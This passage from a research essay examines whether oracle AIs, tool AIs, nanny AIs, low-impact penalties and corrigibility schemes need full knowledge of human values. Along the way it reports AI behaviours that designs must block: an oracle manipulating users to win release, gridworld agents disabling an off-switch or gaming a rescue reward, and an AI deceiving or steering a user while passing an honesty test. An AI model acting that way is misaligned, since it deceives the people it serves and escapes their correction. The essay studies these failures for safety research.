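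Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, developed the safety argument from a draft by Daniel Dewey. He divided oracles into those that pursue a goal and those that merely calculate, and argued that both kinds are either unsafe or FAI-complete. The goal of the first kind would have to rule out coercing people, grabbing resources to compute better answers, tricking users into asking easier questions, and much else. He concluded that the goal must contain a full specification of human values. That doesn't follow, because each item on the list limits how the oracle may treat people, and even a very long list of limits could leave out most of what people care about.

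In the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky and a commenter called Shane discussed whether an oracle that merely calculates could be powerful enough. Shane proposed a machine that turns its data into a huge probability distribution, which people then consult. He compared it to the compression program GZIP. Yudkowsky replied that if the machine searched through arbitrary programs for good predictors, it might find one that predicts well because it contains an unfriendly AI. Shane answered that his machine would do nothing so open-ended. Yudkowsky then asked whether it could infer Newton's laws. Shane guessed that the simplest version could not, so the limits that made his oracle safer also made it weaker.

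### Oracles for questions with checkable answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to restrict the questions put to an oracle without limiting its intelligence. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer to any question. They describe two designs that avoid this.

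The *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the operators switch it off with a reward of zero and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer, waits until the facts are in, and scores it. Let F be the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer, and let I be 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

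R = −I × (F − o)²

The oracle gets no extra reward for an answer that persuades people to release it, because people read the answer only when the reward is zero. It maximizes its expected reward by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, the company earned a fixed amount. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a public forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what each company would earn if the forecast stayed hidden.

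An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would instead forecast 10.5 for the same company, which would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published. For example, if an oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that we would like the oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity, which raises the same problem as telling an AI how to act. The counterfactual oracle avoids that choice because hidden forecasts don't influence anyone.

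The oracle's forecasting task is values-free, since the correct number is the same whatever people care about. If the design works, it is a counterexample to the claim that *any* safe superintelligence is FAI-complete. The design rests on strong assumptions, including that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and can't manipulate the scoring system. People also have to properly score the cases where the answer stays hidden. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. No measurement could score "What should I do?" in this way, so the original reduction doesn't apply.

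The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be harmless. If they trust any five-bit message, the list has 32 answers. Someone with 1,024 possible answers might ask two such oracles for five bits each, but the combined answer could be dangerous even if each part is harmless. This design does allow vaguer questions. The operators could ask which research project will succeed, fund the oracle's choice along with a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, so the right answer depends on their values, but they can apply those values to the finished result without writing them down.

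But restricting the questions may make an oracle too limited to be useful. Arbital's *Oracle* gives the example of a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It might be safe, but "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". Perhaps any oracle that could protect humanity from other AIs would need most of what a Friendly AI needs. This conjecture is more plausible than the original, but it is still unproven, and it sets a very high standard for usefulness. Reliable forecasts of which medicines work would be useful even if they didn't save the world.

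### Tools that show their plans

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. A much more powerful tool would take a request, predict the outcome of every possible action, and report the best one.

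Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) identifies four parts of this design that Karnofsky had not explained: how the tool understands what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without examining all of them, and how it explains the plan. Explaining the plan is harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. A tool with a plan that complicated has to choose what to show the user, and its designers have to decide what counts as a good choice.

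In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. It replies that he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The designers had rewarded the tool for accurate predictions. If they reward it for good outcomes instead, it might tell him something false that leads him to do the right thing. If they reward it for his happiness, it might persuade him to take drugs.

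LessWrong concludes that a tool must be FAI-complete because it makes such choices about display and about how many resources to use. Yudkowsky, more cautious in his reply, argues that a tool and an agent would take mostly the same skills and insights to build, and allows that the tool might turn out to be the better strategy.

How much a tool needs to know about values depends on the range of plans it has to explain. If a tool displayed exactly the consequences its user cared about for every plan, anybody could give it thousands of invented plans, note what it displayed, and reconstruct much of what the user values. But a route planner only has to show times, distances and tolls. If the driver hates a road for her own reasons, she can ignore the suggestion.

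### The nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a different kind of limited machine in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). It would have "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers", and would prevent or delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Goertzel wanted it to keep things under control while people worked out how to make the Singularity go well.

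It is unclear how much a nanny AI would postpone. According to *Nanny AI*, its goals would include reinterpreting those goals when humans ask, and handing control to another AI at a predetermined time. Because the time is fixed, the nanny would not have to judge when humanity is ready. But the goals also mention humanity's extrapolated desires, and a nanny that had to work those out would face the whole problem of values on reflection.

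According to LessWrong, Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon argued that a nanny *is* FAI-complete. In a comment on Chris Hallquist's post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that they had said it *may be* FAI-complete and, if so, would be a Friendly AI under another name. Hallquist replied that this confused the claim that anyone who can build a nanny can also build a Friendly AI with the claim that anyone who has built a nanny has already built a Friendly AI. The second claim implies the first, but the first does not imply the second, because people who know how to build a Friendly AI might choose to build something more modest.

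Even the first claim lacks the kind of support that Yudkowsky gave for the oracle. An all-purpose oracle can print the code of a Friendly AI, but nobody has explained how to get one from a working nanny, which only stops certain projects. A nanny must make value judgments, such as how to weigh privacy against the risk of missing a secret laboratory and how much force it may use. These choices are difficult and the stakes are enormous, but they may require much less than a full account of human values.

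### What today's assistants show

Language models now give useful answers to many everyday versions of "What should I do?" without being correct in every situation. Nobody has obtained a Friendly AI by asking one, but this doesn't refute the reduction, which requires correct answers in every situation.

People who rate the advice often judge it to be good. One example is the Americans who slightly preferred GPT-4o's advice to a newspaper ethicist's. Another comes from *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), which took 307 dilemmas that seemed to offer only two choices and added alternatives, such as compromises. Humans wrote the alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, with the researchers filtering its suggestions. Humans and models both consistently preferred the compromises. Model-written alternatives generally scored higher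 for quality than human ones, although better-constructed alternatives tended to be less feasible in practice.

The answers are much less impressive on questions about what is right. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, in which models tended to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If two flatmates quarrel and each asks the same assistant whether they are in the right, both may be told yes. The same paper cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), who found that different models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas. When two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, unless the dilemma has no single right answer. Models may also fail to follow their own advice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated moral positions differed from their decisions.

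Developers might try to train such contradictions away. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rewarded their own moral arguments. One set of training problems consisted of 156 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky that had passed an automatic logic check. The training made the models "decisive but pliable", which is a bad combination in an adviser. Even a model that never contradicted itself could be consistently wrong, and its users would notice only if they had another way to check the answer.

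## Avoiding harmful side effects

People act on an oracle's answers, but a machine that cleans houses or runs a factory acts on its own. Its designers can usually specify the job, but they can't list everything the machine should leave alone while doing it. Suppose a robot has to cross a room as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot will break the vase if its designers didn't think to tell it not to.

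One remedy would be to instruct a machine to do its task and change little else, a property called *low impact*. Ideally, programmers could define "little" without referring to what people care about. This definition would be values-free, so a robot could leave the vase intact without knowing that anybody likes vases. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed two mathematical definitions of this kind and tested them in simulated worlds.

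### Keeping options open

Both definitions are meant for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designers subtract a penalty from the task reward when the agent disturbs the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that such a penalty needs a baseline to compare the world with and a measure of how far the world has moved from it.

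An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But a single irreversible action makes that impossible, so the agent pays the maximum penalty for the first vase it breaks and nothing extra for the next ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* avoids this by measuring how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

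Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the probability that the agent would ever get from s to x if it tried. If breaking a vase makes 30 of 100 possible states unreachable, the penalty is 0.3, and breaking a second vase increases it. The designers multiply the penalty by a weight β before subtracting it from the reward. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase instead of taking a shortcut that saves only a little time, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

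If the agent's baseline for comparison is the starting state of the world, it also tries to prevent changes that it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt.

The designers could instead use the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted as the baseline. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have fallen off a belt and broken. With this baseline, some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the baseline. The *stepwise* baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent also has to look ahead to account for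 delayed effects. Otherwise, it could put a vase on the belt without being penalized when the vase fell off later.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 episodes in each of three such worlds and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored performance from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. In the third world, where taking the quickest route to the goal means pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck, an agent with no penalty scored 0. Agents penalised using relative reachability with the stepwise baseline scored close to 1 in all three worlds.

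However, the researchers chose β separately for each penalty and world by trying eight settings and keeping the one that performed best. The performance score reflected the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. The choice of β therefore brought some information about values into the experiment, but very little, since choosing among eight settings conveys at most 3 bits.

### The vase and the sand

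*Attainable utility preservation* replaces possible states with arbitrary goals. An *auxiliary goal* is a reward function that the agent is not trying to maximise. The designers can pick such functions at random, and the agent then loses points for changing how well it *could* achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula as

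R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is goal i's *attainable value* after action a, meaning the most reward the agent could then expect to collect if it switched to pursuing goal i, with later rewards counting slightly less. λ is the weight on the penalty.

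In an invented example with two auxiliary goals and λ = 1, a robot can take a shortcut that breaks a vase or a detour that doesn't. The first goal happens to reward states in which the vase is whole, so breaking it lowers that goal's attainable value by 6. The second goal is unrelated to vases. In a variant of the example, a pattern that the wind has left in sand takes the place of the vase. Nobody cares about the pattern, but it is just as hard to restore, and the first goal happens to reward states that contain it.

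| Route | Task reward | Change in goal 1 | Change in goal 2 | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the vase | 8 | −6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Shortcut through the sand | 8 | −6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The robot takes the detour in both cases because the numbers in the formula are identical. It is right to spare the vase, but it wastes 2 points of reward on the sand. To exempt the sand, someone has to tell the robot that the sand doesn't matter.

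That takes some information about values, though not necessarily much. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. If the first goal has weight w, the shortcut scores 8 − 3w, which beats the detour whenever w is less than ⅔. The designers only have to know whether the weights for the vase and the sand are above or below ⅔, not their exact values.

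Random goals can protect a vase because different goals often depend on the same things. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of expensive factory equipment that can make many kinds of widget, so damaging it hampers many goals at once. The designers' true goal is probably one of them, even if nobody has written it down, which is a good reason to expect the penalty to prevent many serious accidents. This overlap doesn't help with the sand, because arbitrary goals can also depend on things that no human goal depends on.

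The penalty is also better at detecting permanent changes than harmful ones. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a limit on how large it can be for changes that the agent can easily undo. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, in at most k steps each way, and each auxiliary goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Moving between the two states changes the attainable value of any goal by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. With γ = 0.97 and k = 2, that is 1.97 out of a possible 33.3. But people may mind a reversible change, such as a robot briefly locking a guest in the bathroom, and not mind an irreversible one, such as a robot burning firewood in a stove.

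Even choosing λ requires a judgement about values. The 2019 version of the formula divides the total change by the total value attainable after doing nothing, instead of by the number of goals. If each goal in the example would have been worth 10, the penalty for breaking the vase would be only 6/20 = 0.3. With λ = 1, the shortcut would score 7.7, which is higher than the detour's score. The robot would take the detour only if λ were greater than about 6.7. Somebody has to decide how much disturbance a point of task reward is worth, and that depends on the task. Most people would accept a broken vase if the robot were rushing to put out a fire.

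### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in five *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them, and for saving a vase from a conveyor belt in the fifth. The researchers deducted 2 points for a side effect, a deduction the agent did not observe. By default, they used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and set λ to 0.67.

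| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, learning by trial and error | Attainable utility, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passed | failed | passed | passed |
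| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed | passed |

The version that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalises only losses of ability, and an agent that avoids being switched off loses nothing. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the table is better evidence about these two design choices than about the difference between states and goals.

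Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Agents with a penalty weight λ above 1 never finished the task. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty was therefore their entire attainable value, which the 2019 formula scales to 1, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ, a negative reward for these agents.

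Gridworlds have at most dozens of states, while a real house has an astronomical number. *SafeLife*, a test environment by Wainwright and Eckersley, has billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

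Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli addressed the problem a year later with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the world into one number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, although it had no particular meaning. The agent's task was to create grey cells in marked places or to remove red ones. It earned no reward for green cells, and the researchers counted disturbances to green patterns as side effects. They compared the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

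| Task | Side effects, relative to the agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

These results are impressive given that nobody designed the goal. In two of the four tasks, the penalty also seemed to help the agent learn the task. A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state caused fewer side effects in some of the tasks where little changed by itself. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

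Using more auxiliary goals had led to fewer side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, using four or eight worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers. At high settings of λ, the agent stopped moving. The main comparisons tested agents in the same eight environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase when the researchers used more environments.

The researchers decided that green cells mattered but never told the agent. The results therefore show that a value-neutral penalty can protect things people care about without information about which things those are. They don't show that it protects only those things, because an agent that preserved worthless patterns would lose points only if this slowed its work.

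*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the penalty to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. Such an agent compares its expectations about each auxiliary goal before and after an action. Low impact ranks fourth of the design's five objectives, ahead of the task itself. The proofs assume only that the auxiliary goals are diverse, so the penalty remains as neutral between vases and sand as the original. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from evaluators such as smaller language models. These scores can bring in human values.

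According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers who work on language-model agents have mostly studied risky actions when evaluating models. For example, ToolEmu replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so testers can discover a dangerous action without suffering its consequences. R-Judge has a model read a record of an agent's actions and judge whether they were risky. These tests assess risk directly, so they don't need a neutral definition of impact, but their designers must decide what counts as risky.

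### Can a powerful machine leave the world alone?

Some researchers hope to learn how to make a powerful AI do even one thing safely before they try to give it human values. A standard test case, from Yudkowsky, is an AI that is able to transform the world but copies a strawberry without doing so. People might then instruct such an AI to do whatever a group of moral philosophers would recommend after a thousand years of thought.

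Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about irrational agents, argues that this order of work is impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI that isn't sealed off cannot avoid affecting the world. It may order materials, people will react to the fact that it exists, and even its smallest actions have chaotic effects on things like the weather.
2. It therefore can't aim for no impact. It has to avoid impacts that are large or dangerous, and accept others in exchange.
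3. Which impacts are "large" or "dangerous" depends on human values.
4. So the AI needs a good understanding of human values before it can safely copy a strawberry.

He supports the third step with an example about planetary orbits. Suppose the AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, so that within a billion years the planets will be noticeably out of place. This effect is enormous when measured by the mass it displaces, and killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Nobody would want the AI to kill everyone to put the planets back. People are indifferent to many other vast effects, such as which storms happen on which days, but care intensely about physically tiny ones, such as whether a key invention gets made.

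One of Armstrong's readers doubted that people are indifferent to the weather. The reader imagined a machine that could knock an apple off a table by running a fan for a few minutes, but foresees that the fan would also steer a hurricane. The reader argued that people leave hurricanes to luck because they can't control them, and would care a great deal if they could. Armstrong replied that people would still mostly be indifferent to a change that kept the overall pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days late. If the reader is right, a machine with more foresight has more side effects to judge, including some that no human has had to consider.

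The third step is convincing, and the sand example supports it on a much smaller scale. The fourth is open to an objection from another reader in the same discussion, who agreed that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, and that any realistic safe AI will therefore contain some information about them. But this is a weak conclusion, because even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a great deal of it. It doesn't follow that the builders must put in *all* of human values. The AI could do what a well-meaning human assistant would do in its place.

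Another participant thought it should be possible to build an AI that makes tea and reliably avoids anything people would find even borderline unacceptable, without learning everything they care about. Armstrong answered that even to make a cup of tea, a powerful AI has to know which trade-offs are acceptable, and that it would then know so much about human preferences that "it may as well be fully aligned anyway".

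His critic replied by comparing two instructions to an assistant. The first is to help as much as possible while being very careful to avoid anything the employer would regard as catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. The second is to do ambitious value learning in every situation, however bizarre. A competent assistant could follow the first by watching, asking questions and acting only when several kinds of evidence suggested that an action was fine. The second is far harder to follow, and a small mistake could be disastrous.

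The critic also suspected that Armstrong was treating values as a long list on which every item takes the builders equal effort. The critic argued that an AI could learn from videos what people widely regard as uncontroversial. The builders would then have to make it *want* to stay within those norms, which would be no harder for complicated norms than for simple ones. The critic is plausibly right about the effort of supplying the information. Making a system act on it is still difficult, but it would be just as difficult if the system had a complete account of human values.

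### When doing nothing is not an option

The two sides of this dispute have different machines in mind. Suppose a machine may always refuse a task, and must refuse if any side effect would be unacceptable. Its owner could discover which side effects are acceptable by giving it many tasks, as with the labels on the eight outcomes, but not which of two unacceptable side effects is worse. So avoiding harm in this way is values-dependent but not values-complete.

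Now suppose the machine can never refuse a job and must always choose the less harmful way to do it. The owner could give it jobs that each require causing one of two side effects, and use its choices to rank every possible side effect, as with the machine that compares any two outcomes. If side effects can include which people are born and which technologies they invent, the ranking covers most of what anyone cares about. A full account of human values would also be enough to produce this ranking. This version of the problem is therefore values-complete, or very nearly so.

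Armstrong's first step suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI is always in the second position, because even its inaction has consequences. Less powerful machines are sometimes in that position too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. An agent that uses the crash as its baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but nobody knows how to define the equivalent for every task. Armstrong's critic proposed that people shouldn't put such a machine in charge of a car or an electricity grid until they have something better. This would exclude some of the most valuable uses of AI, but it seems a reasonable restriction on early systems.

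The trade-offs may also be easy. A machine needs only a very crude account of human values to choose letting the planets drift over killing everyone. Armstrong's argument is stronger when both options would change the world in ways people have never considered. In one of his examples, an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy. Either design would lead to unprecedented situations, so a list of familiar catastrophes wouldn't help the AI choose.

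The reader who had called Armstrong's conclusion weak thought that the AI should then describe both designs to people and ask which they prefer. If their answer depended on the order of the questions, it could ask how they wanted to be asked, and if that also failed, it could choose at random. This is sensible for comparing two designs, but a powerful AI's actions have countless effects. It can't ask about each one, so it has to judge which would matter enough to mention. That judgement requires some knowledge of values, although an occasional unnecessary question does little harm. If the AI asks about a pattern in the sand, it learns that nobody minds.

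Current systems may not ask for clarification even when they obviously need it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* included tasks in which the intended contact was ambiguous, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. The agents had learned from examples of what not to do, but earlier work had suggested that agents need positive examples to learn to recognise a vague request. The failure therefore looks like a gap in their training rather than a limit on what a machine can know about values. An assistant that asks about every trivial detail has the opposite problem, because it never finishes the job.

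## Staying open to correction without manipulating people

Asking people before acting helps only if the machine accepts their answer and hasn't steered them towards it. An AI that keeps people informed and in control, and accepts correction or shutdown, is *corrigible*. Corrigibility appeals to researchers who doubt that anyone can specify human values correctly the first time, because the owners of a corrigible machine could still fix it if it had the wrong values. Nayebi describes corrigibility as an "amoral" safety target, which designers could aim for without specifying all of human values. Stuart Armstrong argues that, except in simple cases, a machine can't keep people in control without working out what they value.

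### Shutdown, deception and steering

In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed a well-known definition of corrigibility that is mostly about an off-switch. In Nayebi's paraphrase, a corrigible machine shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button, and it doesn't press the button itself or get others to press it. Any machines it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Apart from these requirements, it pursues its normal goal.

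Accepting correction depends very little on what people value. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs a safety layer for agents that maximise a utility function, whatever the function. The layer counteracts their incentive to resist when authorised people change their goals. Holtman proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, although a hostile one might contain forces strong enough to break it. Designers have to tell the machine who is authorised, but not what those people care about.

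Avoiding deception requires slightly more knowledge of a person's values. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a machine doesn't need a very accurate model of somebody's preferences to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead her than to invent a plan that does. This is convincing for outright lies. But an estate agent can also mislead a buyer by describing the view and leaving out the damp. To avoid misleading her in this way, a machine has to know which facts would matter to her, which means knowing something about her values, though far from everything.

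The hardest part is to avoid steering what people value. A machine that talks to its users every day will probably influence their values, so it needs a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation.

### The valet and the billionaire

In Armstrong's main example in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), an ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet to bring the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting his best photos on top, which would clearly be manipulation. A good valet would bring a representative selection, or ask the billionaire about his criteria and choose photos relevant to them.

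The answer is less obvious if the billionaire is wrong about himself. Suppose he claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Should the valet coax him? If the coaxing fails, should the valet take flattery into account anyway? Perhaps only a conversational trick that counts as manipulation would get him to admit it.

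Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime. He underestimates how senile he is, and his picture of himself in his prime is badly wrong. The valet could defer to the billionaire as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he thinks he was. Each might write a different will, and an instruction to keep "him" in control doesn't specify which one.

In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or focus on health, animals or economic development. All of these approaches broadly fit the billionaire's existing values.

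Suppose he would choose a volunteer-run hospice if he first heard about administrative costs, malaria nets if he first heard about lives saved per pound, and a donkey sanctuary if he first saw the photographs. In each case, everything he learns is true, he makes the decision himself, and he is happy with it afterwards. He seems to be in control every time, so telling the valet to keep him in control doesn't settle what the valet should present first. Refusing to teach him isn't neutral either, and it isn't what he asked for.

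Armstrong argues that no list of forbidden methods would be enough to prevent manipulation by an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation. The AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, but it could get the same result by pleasanter means. Its designers would instead have to compare what a person ends up valuing with some ideal version of what that person should value. That requires the AI to work out the person's true values. Armstrong concludes that "strong, long-term corrigibility is a subset of the problem of learning human values". He adds that an AI that had learned those values might as well pursue them directly.

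"Subset" means only that a full account of the billionaire's values would be enough for the valet to avoid steering him wrongly. For the strongest version of corrigibility, the reverse is also true, which makes it values-complete. If the valet's help always left the billionaire exactly where his true values would put him, the billionaire's choices would reveal a full ranking of his options, as with the machine that compares any two outcomes.

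Armstrong also allows for a weaker version, in which the AI works out a range of acceptable outcomes and keeps the person within it. He thinks even this takes "almost all the work" of establishing human values, but how much it takes depends on how wide the range is. A valet who only has to stop the billionaire from leaving his fortune to a swindler needs to know much less than one who has to choose between malaria nets and donkeys.

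Despite his conclusion, Armstrong was working on techniques for moderate corrigibility, which he compared to training wheels. One technique is to make an AI indifferent to certain ways of influencing people. He thought such methods would, at best, make the AI's influence on someone's values more like a random walk than a plan. That could be good enough for an adviser that people use while working out what a more powerful AI should value.

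### "What are you trying to achieve?"

In the discussion beneath *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano proposed judging an AI by what it is trying to do. If asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value X without his knowledge, he would say no, even if he enjoyed the conversation with it. So he would ask the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it admitted it was trying to change his mind, he would tell it that it had misunderstood what he wanted, and a corrigible AI would stop.

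An AI could lie in reply, but Christiano would then ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To keep him fooled, it would have to tell many lies that fit together, which is a far more blatant failure than slanting a conversation. He thought a series of such tests could show whether an AI was behaving corrigibly or constructing an elaborate deception, with no ambiguous cases in between. The questioner needs to know very little about his own values, because he only has to notice that the AI is trying to change them without his knowledge.

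Armstrong considered this better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but pointed out that it is easy to mislead people with truthful answers. A manipulative valet could truthfully reply that he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. The test also doesn't help much in the charity case, where the AI has to determine the billionaire's preferences.

Another participant thought nearly all the valet's options in the charity case were corrigible if he had no ulterior motive. It would be fine to emphasise administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because they make charities easier for the AI to evaluate. Ideally, the AI would list all the approaches it expected to convince him and ask which he endorsed. This rules out selfish steering, but the AI still has to describe the approaches in some order and at some length, and the billionaire may have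 no view on which he should endorse.

Wei Dai objects that an AI could mislead its user without any ulterior motive. Suppose an AI sincerely tells its user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, she probably ought to value X, and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. But it gives some types of argument too much weight, and in making the arguments easy to understand, it also makes them very convincing. She asks plenty of questions, gets honest answers, and still ends up convinced of something false. The AI passes Christiano's test because it isn't hiding anything.

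Christiano claims in *Corrigibility* that there is a broad "basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. An AI that knows its user's preferences only roughly still knows that she would want it to understand them better. It will therefore accept corrections and build successors that understand her better, so small errors tend to shrink. An AI that cooperates only because it shares her long-term values lacks this protection, since a slight difference in values could make them adversaries.

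Wei Dai asked whether the AI answers to the user as she was at the start or as she is now. In the first case, nothing pulls the AI back towards her original beliefs once it has convinced her of something wrong. In the second, it may stay in the basin, but it can move the basin by changing her mind.

Christiano wanted the AI to influence the current user's values only in the way she wants, so that she is no worse off than if she had reflected normally. Wei Dai replied that small errors about how she wants her values to change could snowball. She might also have little idea of how she wants them to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the result. The AI would then in effect be choosing the idealising procedure, perhaps gradually, over years of ordinary conversation.

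Wei Dai wanted an AI that is as competent at philosophy as at science and persuasion, so that it doesn't become better at convincing people than at telling whether it is right. Neither he nor Christiano expected an AI that never makes moral mistakes. Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't provide this philosophical competence, but considered it a significantly lower priority. For example, he suggested that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they hadn't endorsed. Wei Dai expected superintelligent AIs to mediate all or most human interactions, and so to have a much greater effect than any other change in communications technology.

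They therefore largely agreed on what corrigibility leaves out. An AI doesn't need to weigh philosophical arguments well to book a train, but it does to give moral guidance. Building an adviser that reliably weighed them well on any topic would be metaphilosophy-hard.

### How persuasive are machines?

Armstrong's argument against a list of forbidden methods assumes that an AI has almost unlimited power to persuade. Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions have since measured how persuasive current models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by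 text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

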